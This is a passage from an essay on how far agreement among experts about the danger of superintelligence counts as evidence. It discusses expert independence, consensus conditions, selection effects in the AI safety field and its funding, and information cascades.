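The second bracket measures the evidence the second expert adds. He adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A blind follower is certain to agree in either case, so the bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and he adds nothing. Someone who adopts the first expert's opinions 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they are true, also adds nothing, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is 1. An expert who agrees 80 per cent of the time when the first is right and 40 per cent of the time when the first is wrong doubles the odds.

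Goldman describes two ways to meet this requirement. The second expert can reach the conclusion independently, for example by running his own experiment. Or he can listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections she had missed, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. So a researcher who learned the case for danger from Bostrom's book and then tried hard to refute it can add evidence, even though the book caused his belief. But his agreement adds none if he would have found a bad version of the argument equally convincing.

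Goldman disagreed with the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that laypeople could assume experts are independent until someone shows otherwise, because people who work in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person. He concluded that laypeople should not choose between two camps by numbers alone, since a smaller camp whose members are more reliable and more independent can provide stronger evidence.

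An expert's stated opinion may already take other experts' opinions into account. Hinton's own estimate of the chance of extinction is above 50 per cent, but he has explained that he lowers his public figure to allow for colleagues who see less risk. That is reasonable, but a reader who averages his public figure with those colleagues' figures counts their views twice.

### How many opinions a crowd contains

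Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, there are *n* equally accurate experts and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same error. The effective number of independent opinions is then

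*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation *r* between experts' errors is 0.2, a hundred experts count as about 5 independent ones (100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8). Recruiting more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is 5 here.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
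| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a hundred independent endorsements multiply the odds by about 400 quadrillion, which would settle almost any question, while five independent endorsements multiply them by less than 8. Using the effective number this way is only a rough illustration, because Clemen and Winkler's formula applies to errors in numerical estimates, such as dates or temperatures, rather than to yes-or-no endorsements. The earlier example of shared evidence gives a similar result that is exact. Each expert in that example has a likelihood ratio of 0.62 ÷ 0.38, or about 1.6, but if a thousand of them all endorse a claim, their combined ratio is only 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.

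Experts' judgements are often highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual sales of pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures cannot be used directly in the formula, because forecasts correlate partly when they are accurate. Two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any errors.

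Broomell and Budescu also modelled where the correlation comes from. The most important factor was how much the pieces of information overlapped. Experts who weigh different indicators will still agree if those indicators rise and fall together, so variety among experts helps less when their information is similar. Nobody can calculate *r* for judgements about superintelligence, because measuring an error requires knowing the right answer. A reader has to guess *r* from how the experts formed their views.

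### What dependent experts can still add

A very strict demand for independence would rule out most of science, since scientists read each other's work and build on it. It would also make discussion look harmful, although discussion is how groups catch mistakes. David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), replied to Goldman that the principle behind the guru example "is not in general true". The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further, arguing that even completely dependent opinions can count.

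In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Barnett explains her argument with a logic exam. You are cheating and see that Anna has given one answer while Beth and Chad have given the other. All three are good at logic, but Chad copied from Beth. If he checked her working first, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. Even if he checked only that she was good at logic, you have learned that someone sensible trusts her. Similarly, a computer scientist who defers to Hinton after considering Hinton's record gives outsiders a little evidence that he is reliable, but no direct evidence about superintelligence.

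Barnett accepts this but thinks numbers can still be worthless, even when everyone is rational. He imagines that Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people use its strut. Both methods are 90 per cent reliable and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the odds are even, because the millions all use the same method and so count as one opinion. Barnett's general rule is that an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already counted.

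An expert's opinion is weaker evidence when it was easy to predict, so one more MIRI researcher who thinks superintelligence is dangerous is very weak evidence. If LeCun announced that he feared extinction, that would count for more than a hundred such researchers, because hardly anyone would have predicted it.

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén tried to prove that, other things being equal, agreement is more reliable when experts are less influenced by one another. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found a fault in the proof. Dellsén assumed that a group of independent experts and a group of dependent ones are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Dependent experts agree more often overall, so under that assumption all their extra agreement must be on falsehoods. If instead the two groups are equally likely to agree on falsehoods, agreement among the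 dependent experts is more reliable.

Wright still values independence, but for the variety of criticism it allows. Ten identical experts who think separately in effect check the same evidence ten times. Two experts with different knowledge may do better by talking, since each can rule out alternatives that the other could not. Their opinions become less independent but more reliable. On this account, a machine-learning engineer and a historian of technology could improve each other's judgements about superintelligence through discussion, provided that neither simply defers to the other.

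### Ruling out other explanations

Goldman considers experts one at a time. In 2003 Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher of history, set three conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation for a group's agreement. The members must agree freely. The group must be varied enough that no shared interest, ideology or bias could explain the agreement, and large enough that chance is a poor explanation too. Soviet biologists' support for Trofim Lysenko's theories fails the first condition, because dissenters could be sent to a labour camp.

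According to Tucker, quoted on the blog Vridar (2025), a consensus of hundreds of people is usually large enough if they are "geographically, institutionally, and professionally dispersed". If only a handful of people are competent to judge a question, they may well know the answer, but their agreement cannot show outsiders that they do, so outsiders have to follow the reasoning.

Tucker thought it very unlikely that groups with different biases would all make the same mistake. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), replies that this has happened. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An influential scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive there. Drug companies made more money selling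 antacids indefinitely than they would have made from a single course of antibiotics. These influences were largely unrelated, but all favoured the same error. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

Miller also notes that a consensus need not be unanimous. If 100 people each independently have a 95 per cent chance of believing something, the chance that all of them believe it is about 0.6 per cent, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 per cent. Biases that pull most people the same way can therefore produce overwhelming agreement even when unanimity is very unlikely. A safety researcher's career interests, a company's wish to make its product look powerful and a politician's wish to regulate could all encourage alarm about superintelligence, though their motives differ.

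Miller proposes three conditions of his own, which groups can meet to varying degrees. The first is that the experts share standards of evidence and mean the same things by basic terms. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates agreed on a document partly by leaving phrases such as "family planning" open to interpretation. They could act together on the document, but their agreement was not evidence for any definite claim.

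Miller's second condition is that varied lines of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. Tucker wanted a varied group largely because people who differ tend to use different evidence. Miller asks for varied evidence directly, since people with very different backgrounds may all be relying on one study.

Miller's third condition is that the people who agree are socially diverse. He imagines a consensus that second-hand smoke does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study that all seem sound but turn out to have been partly paid for by tobacco companies. The evidence still appears to converge, but the funding now better explains why. Goldman cites a real correlation between funding and conclusions. In a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable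 conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

A group can also agree in public for reasons that have little to do with the truth. In a 1956 National Academy of Sciences report on radiation, leading American geneticists concealed large disagreements about safe doses because they feared losing authority to physicists and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. Miller adds that a consensus that fails his conditions may still be correct. Its members may have excellent arguments, but their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe them.

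### Climate science and superintelligence

People who cite expert agreement about AI sometimes have climate science in mind, where a similar appeal works well. In the comparison below, the climate claim is that human activity has caused most of the recent warming.

| Condition | Human-caused warming | Danger from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No coercion | Met | Mostly met, though private views may differ from public ones |
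| A large, dispersed group agrees | Met | Met for the serious-work claim, not shown for the present-methods claim |
| No shared bias explains the agreement | Mostly met | Unclear |
| Shared terms and standards of evidence | Met | Mostly unmet |
| Varied evidence converges | Met | Partly met |
| Socially diverse people agree | Mostly met | Partly met for the serious-work claim, unclear for the others |

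Climate scientists can draw on thermometers, satellites, ice cores and laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Different specialists collect these data with different instruments, so an error in one source would not spread to the rest. Scientists can also test their models by simulating the twentieth century and comparing the results with what happened.

The models are much less independent than their number suggests, because research groups borrow ideas and code from one another. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tested 24 of them against the climate of the twentieth century and found that they amounted to far fewer than 24 independent models. Models from the same research centre were especially alike, but the similarities extended across all of them. Pennell and Reichler warned that common ways of combining models could make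 predictions overconfident. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, reports that the average of the models is generally more accurate than any single one, but adds that a result they all share may come from a shared error. Annan (2017) complains that even in this field, researchers often mention independence and rarely define it.

The case for human-caused warming rests on thermometer readings and the physics of carbon dioxide, not on how many climate models agree. That evidence would remain even if every model shared a flaw.

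The evidence about superintelligence is varied too, but its variety gives less assurance. It includes the theoretical argument from instrumental convergence and the behaviour of real systems in games and in experiments on deception. These two lines of evidence come from different methods, which counts in their favour. But to support a conclusion about superintelligence, both require the assumption that what is true of an idealised agent, or of a weaker system, will be true of a far more capable one. If that assumption is wrong, both are undermined, and nobody can test it on a superintelligence in advance. Some evidence also points the other way, including Amodei's report of humanlike motivations in models.

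The lack of shared terms is easier to see, because experts mean different outcomes by p(doom) and have no agreed standard for what should raise or lower the number. The Center for AI Safety's statement, like the Cairo document, was acceptable to people with very different beliefs, so it is poor evidence for any particular level of risk. That range of beliefs does little to weaken the claim that the risk deserves serious work.

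People with different training and interests also accept some version of the serious-work claim, including academics, company executives and many machine-learning researchers with no special interest in the subject. The present-methods claim depends much more on specialists who know one another and have read the same few authors. Some of these specialists chose the field because they already believed something like the claim. For outsiders, this resembles Tucker's case of the handful of experts on an esoteric question.

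### Disagreement as evidence

Experts have disagreed for years about most versions of the claim that superintelligence is dangerous. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that experts in a mature technical field do not disagree so sharply about how their own machines work. They suggest that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. But in AI, even the three scientists who shared the Turing Award are divided. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the field is at a stage like alchemy.

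Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a technology is usually safer when the science behind it is immature. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies train their systems, so they can make them more powerful without understanding how the systems work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists who could grow ever larger bombs while still disputing the basic principles of explosions.

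The argument that disagreement reveals an immature field is fairly persuasive. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory early in his career, and if people with such similar training can't agree, their technical knowledge evidently doesn't settle the matter. But experts in an immature field would also disagree if superintelligence were going to be safe and they did not yet know enough to show it. The disagreement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that superintelligence would be catastrophic, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that it does not establish their thesis. The disagreement supports the serious-work claim much better, since powerful machines that their makers don't understand are worth worrying about even if they turn out to be harmless.

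Sceptics can draw the opposite lesson, that when experts disagree nobody should believe either side. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, notes that the ancient Greek sceptics argued this way. In an example that Kelly (2010) discusses, two equally good observers watch the end of a horse race and name different winners. Many people think that both should suspend judgement until they learn more. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out the reasoning. If two experts regard each other as equally likely to be mistaken about a question, neither has a reason to prefer her own answer.

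This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe, and equally to LeCun's "zero concerns". Suspending judgement about superintelligence means treating catastrophe as a real possibility, just as suspending judgement about the race means treating either horse as a possible winner. A reader who gave equal weight to Hinton's public figure of 10 to 20 per cent and a figure of zero would get 5 to 10 per cent, which is enough for the probability claim. The reasoning also assumes that the experts are equally reliable, which laypeople can't easily check when the experts' forecasting records are limited.

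Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to assess the arguments for themselves. Yudkowsky defended this principle years earlier in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, a pavement is more likely to be slippery at night because a sprinkler runs then. Once you know the sprinkler is on, you learn nothing more about the pavement from the time of day. Likewise, someone who fully understands an expert's argument gains little from knowing who made it. But most people cannot fully assess arguments about superintelligence, so they turn to experts.

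Goldman suggests that laypeople can watch a debate and notice which side answers the other's objections. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that many who dismiss the danger offer little counterargument. That is unfair to LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor, who have all given reasons for their views. A layperson could reasonably ask how well the pessimists have answered them. But Goldman warns that a quick and polished debater can seem better informed than he is, so she would need to judge the answers carefully.

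## Who becomes an AI safety expert

A journalist or senator who wants an expert on the danger of superintelligence often ends up talking to someone who works on AI safety. Many people in that field chose it because they were already worried. Their agreement may therefore reflect a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people join a group partly because they hold the belief in question.

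Suppose 10,000 people hear the argument that superintelligence would be catastrophic, and 5 per cent of them, or 500, find it convincing. Half of those 500 go to work on the problem. Of the 9,500 who are unconvinced, 1 per cent join anyway, perhaps because the work is interesting or somebody offers them a grant. The field then has 250 believers and 95 doubters, so a survey would show that about 72 per cent of its experts accept an argument that 95 per cent of the original audience did not believe.

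This example does not assume that the argument is sound or unsound. Believers were 50 times as likely to join as doubters, so the odds of belief were 50 times as high in the field (about 2.6:1) as in the audience (1:19). Suppose the argument would have convinced 20 per cent of the audience if it were true and 5 per cent if it were false. An endorsement from a random member of the audience then has a likelihood ratio of 4. With the same recruitment, 93 per cent of the field would be convinced if the argument were true and 72 per cent if it were false, so an endorsement from a random member of the field has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

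People also leave the field. Suppose 50 of the 250 believers study the argument for a few years and come to doubt it. If they stay, 58 per cent of the field is convinced, but if they move on to other work, the figure is 68 per cent. A survey of current members would then miss the people who examined the argument closely and rejected it.

### The routes in

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people enter the field. (Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the largest funder of AI safety.) Many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join. Newcomers often meet the arguments on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many researchers also publish their work. A more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people only once they have earned "significant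 trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough.

Effective altruism supplied much of AI safety's early talent and money, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Programmes such as ARENA and MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) provide further training. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and it became almost as hard to get into as Harvard. With that much competition, mentors can presumably choose people who already know the field's arguments well, and outsiders who know those arguments well have usually taken them seriously.

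Personal contacts matter too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take on someone he already knew. *Now What? Why Field Builders Need More Skin in the Game* criticises the popular recruiting argument that anyone who brings in "two other people like me" has multiplied their own impact. A field that grew this way would have many members who think alike.

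Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher in information studies, and her colleagues examined this recruitment in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they analysed online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group on Bostrom's book, move on to the forums, take a job at an AI company because of what she read there, and keep up with the field through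 papers posted on the same forums.

The study describes one community and does not examine others in depth, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, economics. It also can't establish how much more likely worried people are to join, which is the number that matters most in the worked example.

Some of Ahmed's observations suggest that the ratio is well below 50. She kept meeting people in effective altruism T-shirts and the like who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. Computer science professors took Bankman-Fried's grants to avoid teaching for a semester, without looking into what the donors believed. These people are like the 95 doubters in the example, and the more of them there are, the more the field's opinions will resemble everyone else's.

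Critics of AI safety have their own selection effect. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue on power in AI. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that she had found contributors by asking around for papers on that theme that had not found a publisher. Unsurprisingly, the contributors broadly agreed with one another.

Outsiders may not notice any of this. Ahmed says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI came from AI safety. She worries that readers mistake their views for the consensus of AI experts in general.

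### Who pays

A few donors pay for most AI safety work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gives estimates for 13 funders.

| Funder | Donated in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
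| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven others | about $32m | about $138m |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 per cent of the listed total for 2025 and 54 per cent for 2026. Both figures are rough because some funders give to others on the list, so some money is counted twice. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 also covers all catastrophic risks, so its share of AI safety funding that year is probably lower than 54 per cent. But the table understates how much of the funding depends on one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They provide most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

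The OpenAI Foundation, the biggest new donor, owns a large stake in OpenAI. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that the other big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that growing public interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from new converts.

A funder can affect what the field believes by paying for work that makes sense if the danger is real, even if it never asks applicants for their p(doom). A researcher who decides that the danger is negligible has little reason to apply for another grant to reduce it, and may need to find another job. The people who assess applications can also have strong views. Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making platform that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, lists Yudkowsky and Soares among its fifteen evaluators.

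By default, Coefficient gives its equity in AI companies to a malaria charity so that it does not profit from companies affected by the policy work it funds. This removes a financial motive for playing the danger down or up, but it does not address the effect of paying mostly people who already believe in the danger.

### A survey of the field's leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small private meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. Grace's surveys of machine-learning researchers asked about a very similar outcome and found a median of 5 per cent, which was the lowest answer anybody at the summit gave.

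The obvious objection is that unworried people would not have attended. The organisers acknowledged this, noting that attendees had chosen to work on existential risk, probably because they thought it important. People who care mainly about AI's present harms tend to call their work AI ethics and would have been unlikely to come. One critic added that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, and had circulated memos by some of its most prominent proponents before polling the attendees. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon determined which memos got the most attention.

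The guest list may also have left out some of the most alarmed people. Other commenters doubted that it fully represented MIRI's circle and the campaigners for a pause in AI development. So the direction of the summit's bias is clear relative to AI researchers in general, but much less clear relative to the AI safety community.

Concern was a condition of entry, but respondents agreed on little else. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent. On balance, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, while 73 per cent wanted more spent on the risk that people would use AI to seize power. Anyone who cites the 25 per cent as the field's view of misaligned superintelligence is overlooking the concern about people seizing power.

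### Knowledge and concern

People who work in AI safety may be more worried because they know more. Field gives this explanation for the weak link he found between knowing about instrumental convergence and being concerned. His abstract says that only 21 per cent of respondents "had heard of" the concept, but this understates their familiarity with it. In the results, 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, about 16 per cent knew a little, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it.

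Field found a larger gap for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among the roughly 26 people who knew the concept, 15 per cent, or about four people, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", against 41 per cent of the rest. But Field's ten or so safety researchers were probably among the 26, and they disagreed strongly with the statement. If all ten knew the concept and none agreed, then four of the other sixteen agreed, or 25 per cent. Excluding the safety researchers would then shrink the gap from 26 percentage points to 16.

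Someone who has never come across AI safety concepts can't have weighed the case for danger properly. But people also pick up the vocabulary on forums and in fellowships that attract worried people, so knowing it is partly a sign of where someone has spent their time. If people who know the terms are more worried than others, that doesn't by itself show that learning the terms made them worried.

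In an experiment, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, an essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the argument, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and none of them spent more than a few minutes on it.

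A better experiment would use a real course. Researchers could randomly select several hundred machine-learning scientists and pay them enough that even uninterested scientists would take part. They would record everyone's level of concern, then randomly assign half to spend some weeks studying the strongest arguments from both sides while the other half studied something unrelated. If knowledge produces concern, the first half should end up more worried than the second. If concern leads people to study, the course should change little, and initial concern should predict who keeps reading after the payments stop. A cheaper version would have a fellowship choose randomly among its borderline applicants and survey those it accepted and rejected a few years later, although everyone in that sample would already have been interested enough to apply.

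Both effects could be real. Even a large rise in concern would show only that the argument is persuasive, and some bad arguments are persuasive too, so the course would have to include the best objections.

### Labs and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025 with current and former staff of frontier labs, academics and a few others. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought it would speed up every other danger and leave institutions too little time to adapt.

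The 25 participants were not a random sample, so agreement among 20 of them may not reflect a consensus in the field. The team invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on topics such as self-improving AI, and ten through professional contacts and the recommendations of earlier interviewees. People who have published on intelligence explosions are more likely than most to think the subject important, whether they are believers or critics. The team did ask interviewees to suggest people who disagreed with them, and does not claim to have found a consensus.

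The disagreement between lab researchers and academics is more informative than the headline figure. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work through steady improvement, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. Lab staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, but one doctoral student said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups said that most of their colleagues shared their views.

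*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) lists three explanations that interviewees gave for the divide between lab researchers and academics: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies (selection), people inside the companies have seen progress exceed expectations (proximity), and the companies want to impress investors (hype). Of these, only proximity would make the lab researchers better judges than the academics.

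Former lab staff offer a rough test of the proximity explanation. They have seen much of the same progress as current staff but no longer work there, so if the explanation is right, the two groups should hold similar views. The four whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views about whether the path was clear, which counts slightly against it. But four people are too few to settle much, and they may have left because they had doubts. A more useful study would survey doctoral students before they choose between a lab and a university, and again a few years later. If the future lab staff already expected faster progress as students, selection explains at least part of the divide. If they changed their minds after arriving, they either learned from the evidence or absorbed their colleagues' views, and the survey would not show which.

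### Selection in the other direction

Interviewees described the academics who move to frontier labs as "deep believers". These academics believe in the technology's power, which is a separate question from its danger. Field found that his interviewees disagreed about whether AI could improve itself beyond human ability and, separately, about whether the result would be good. Labs select heavily for people who believe AI could improve itself this way, but they could select for or against people who think it is dangerous.

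Some people join or found AI companies because they are worried and want to influence what happens. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher quoted by Transformer, found this suspicious. He said that if people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three largest oil companies, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong. Other worried people turn down lab jobs or resign because they think the work makes catastrophe more likely, a reason optimists don't have.

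Suppose 1,000 qualified people could work at a lab, and 300 of them think superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. If 20 per cent of the unworried take a job there but only 5 per cent of the worried do, the lab hires 140 unworried people and 15 worried ones. Fewer than 10 per cent of its staff expect a catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent of the qualified people. A sceptic who then argued that the people who build AI are not afraid of it would be making the same mistake as someone who relies on the 72 per cent in the first example.

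Safety organisations can also become more selective after a bad experience. When three people left a forecasting organisation to start an AI company, one member of the community argued that such organisations should hire more carefully. They agreed that varied viewpoints help to counter bias, but thought this worked only if less worried colleagues did not use what they learned to speed up AI. The reaction is understandable, but more selective hiring would increase agreement in surveys of safety researchers even if nobody had learned anything new about superintelligence.

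### What other specialities do

Every speciality selects for people who think its subject matters. Hardly anyone who thinks cancer is trivial becomes an oncologist, yet this doesn't lead patients to discount an oncologist's diagnosis. Transformer worries that AI safety is insular, but accepts that gatekeeping and tribalism are common side effects of expertise in any field.

The comparison with oncology is a good reply to anyone who would dismiss safety researchers altogether. How people came to hold a belief doesn't show that it is false or make their arguments any weaker. But the comparison is limited. Oncologists enter the profession believing that cancer is serious, but patients ask them other questions, such as whether a particular lump is malignant, and a biopsy can prove their answer wrong. Many safety researchers enter the field already believing that advanced AI could be catastrophic,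 which is very nearly what the public asks them. Philosophers of religion may be a closer parallel. They are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, and they know the arguments better than anyone, yet few atheists feel obliged to convert because most of these specialists are believers.

Selection does less harm in a field where outsiders regularly check the results, because a shared bias is then more likely to be found. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for such checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Even that would be low for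 a field whose members mostly start from the same worry.

Disagreement within the field is stronger evidence than agreement, because selection makes disagreement less likely. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. McLean admits that everyone approached was "at least somewhat bought into" the idea that AI is an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available. Many of the 17 held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but McLean found more opposition to such views than expected, and a field more divided than outsiders might infer. That all 17 took the risk seriously is no evidence for the serious-work claim, since none of them would have been on the list otherwise. Their doubts about the traditional view are some evidence against it, because the field had every chance to select people who believed it.

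## How a view spreads through the research community

Selection affects who enters AI safety, but people go on forming opinions after they arrive, largely by listening to colleagues. A researcher who studies deception in language models can't also become an expert on when AGI will arrive and whether governments could enforce a pause, though the value of her work depends on both. So she defers, adopting a view because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons herself. That is usually sensible for her, but it misleads anyone who later counts her as an independent supporter of the view.

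An idea can become the field's default in a few steps. Someone posts an argument for it on a forum. A few respected people call the argument important, perhaps after checking it or perhaps because it sounds right. The organiser of an introductory course adds it to the reading list, and a funder starts supporting projects that assume the idea is right. Newcomers then learn the idea as background knowledge and repeat it because everyone they know does.

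One safety researcher, who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent, complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that this process works as well for false claims as for true ones. A blog post makes a claim feel intuitive, and readers call it "worth looking into". Other people hear it discussed so often that they begin to find it plausible, and before long some researchers take it for granted in their work. His example was the claim that advanced AI systems trained to imitate humans would probably kill everyone. He thought it was false and knew of no peer-reviewed paper or academic book that defended it.

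A survey still counts someone who picks up an argument this way as a believer. But if he would have accepted a bad argument just as readily, his belief adds nothing to the evidence, like that of a follower of Goldman's guru.

### Information cascades

Researchers can follow one another into a mistake without being lazy or dishonest. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that this can happen even when everyone is perfectly rational. In an information cascade, people follow those before them and ignore their own evidence.

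In the model, people decide one after another whether to accept a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Each person has a private piece of evidence, which in this example points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and can see what earlier people decided but not their evidence. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Ann decides first and follows her own evidence, so Bob can infer what it was from her decision. If his evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same decision, and if it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. If Ann and Bob both accept the claim, Carol, who is third, accepts it too, even if her own evidence is against it, because Ann certainly had favourable evidence and Bob probably did. The next person therefore can't learn anything about Carol's evidence from her decision, so he is in the same position as she was, and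 so is everyone after him. If Ann and Bob disagree, their evidence cancels out and Carol is in the position Ann was in.

Ann and Bob, the first two to decide, are both right 59.5 per cent of the time and both wrong 19.5 per cent of the time. In the remaining 21 per cent they split and the process restarts. The group therefore ends up wrong with probability 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent. The thousandth person would have been wrong 30 per cent of the time on her own, so she does only slightly better in the group. If just 11 people had shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about 8 per cent of the time.

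The likelihood ratio of the whole group's agreement is 0.595 ÷ 0.195, or about 3, whether the group has ten members or ten thousand. Better private evidence raises this ratio, but extra members still add no evidence once a cascade has begun.

| Accuracy of each person's evidence | Chance that the group settles on the wrong answer | Likelihood ratio of its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 1.7 |
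| 70% | 25% | 3.1 |
| 80% | 14% | 6.0 |
| 90% | 6% | 15.5 |

A group can become less accurate when a slightly better expert gives their opinion first. If Ann's evidence were 71 per cent accurate and everyone knew it, Bob would do better to copy her even when his own evidence disagreed, and so would everyone else. The group would then be wrong 29 per cent of the time instead of 25. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reports that the judges of the ancient Sanhedrin avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority, and that some US Navy courts still follow a similar order. AI safety developed in roughly the opposite order, as many of its members read Yudkowsky or Bostrom before they had any opinion of their own.

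Stubborn people are useful in this model. Suppose Bob overrates his evidence and always follows it, while everyone else knows how good it really is. Others can now infer his evidence from his decision, and the group's chance of ending up wrong falls from 25 per cent to about 19 per cent.

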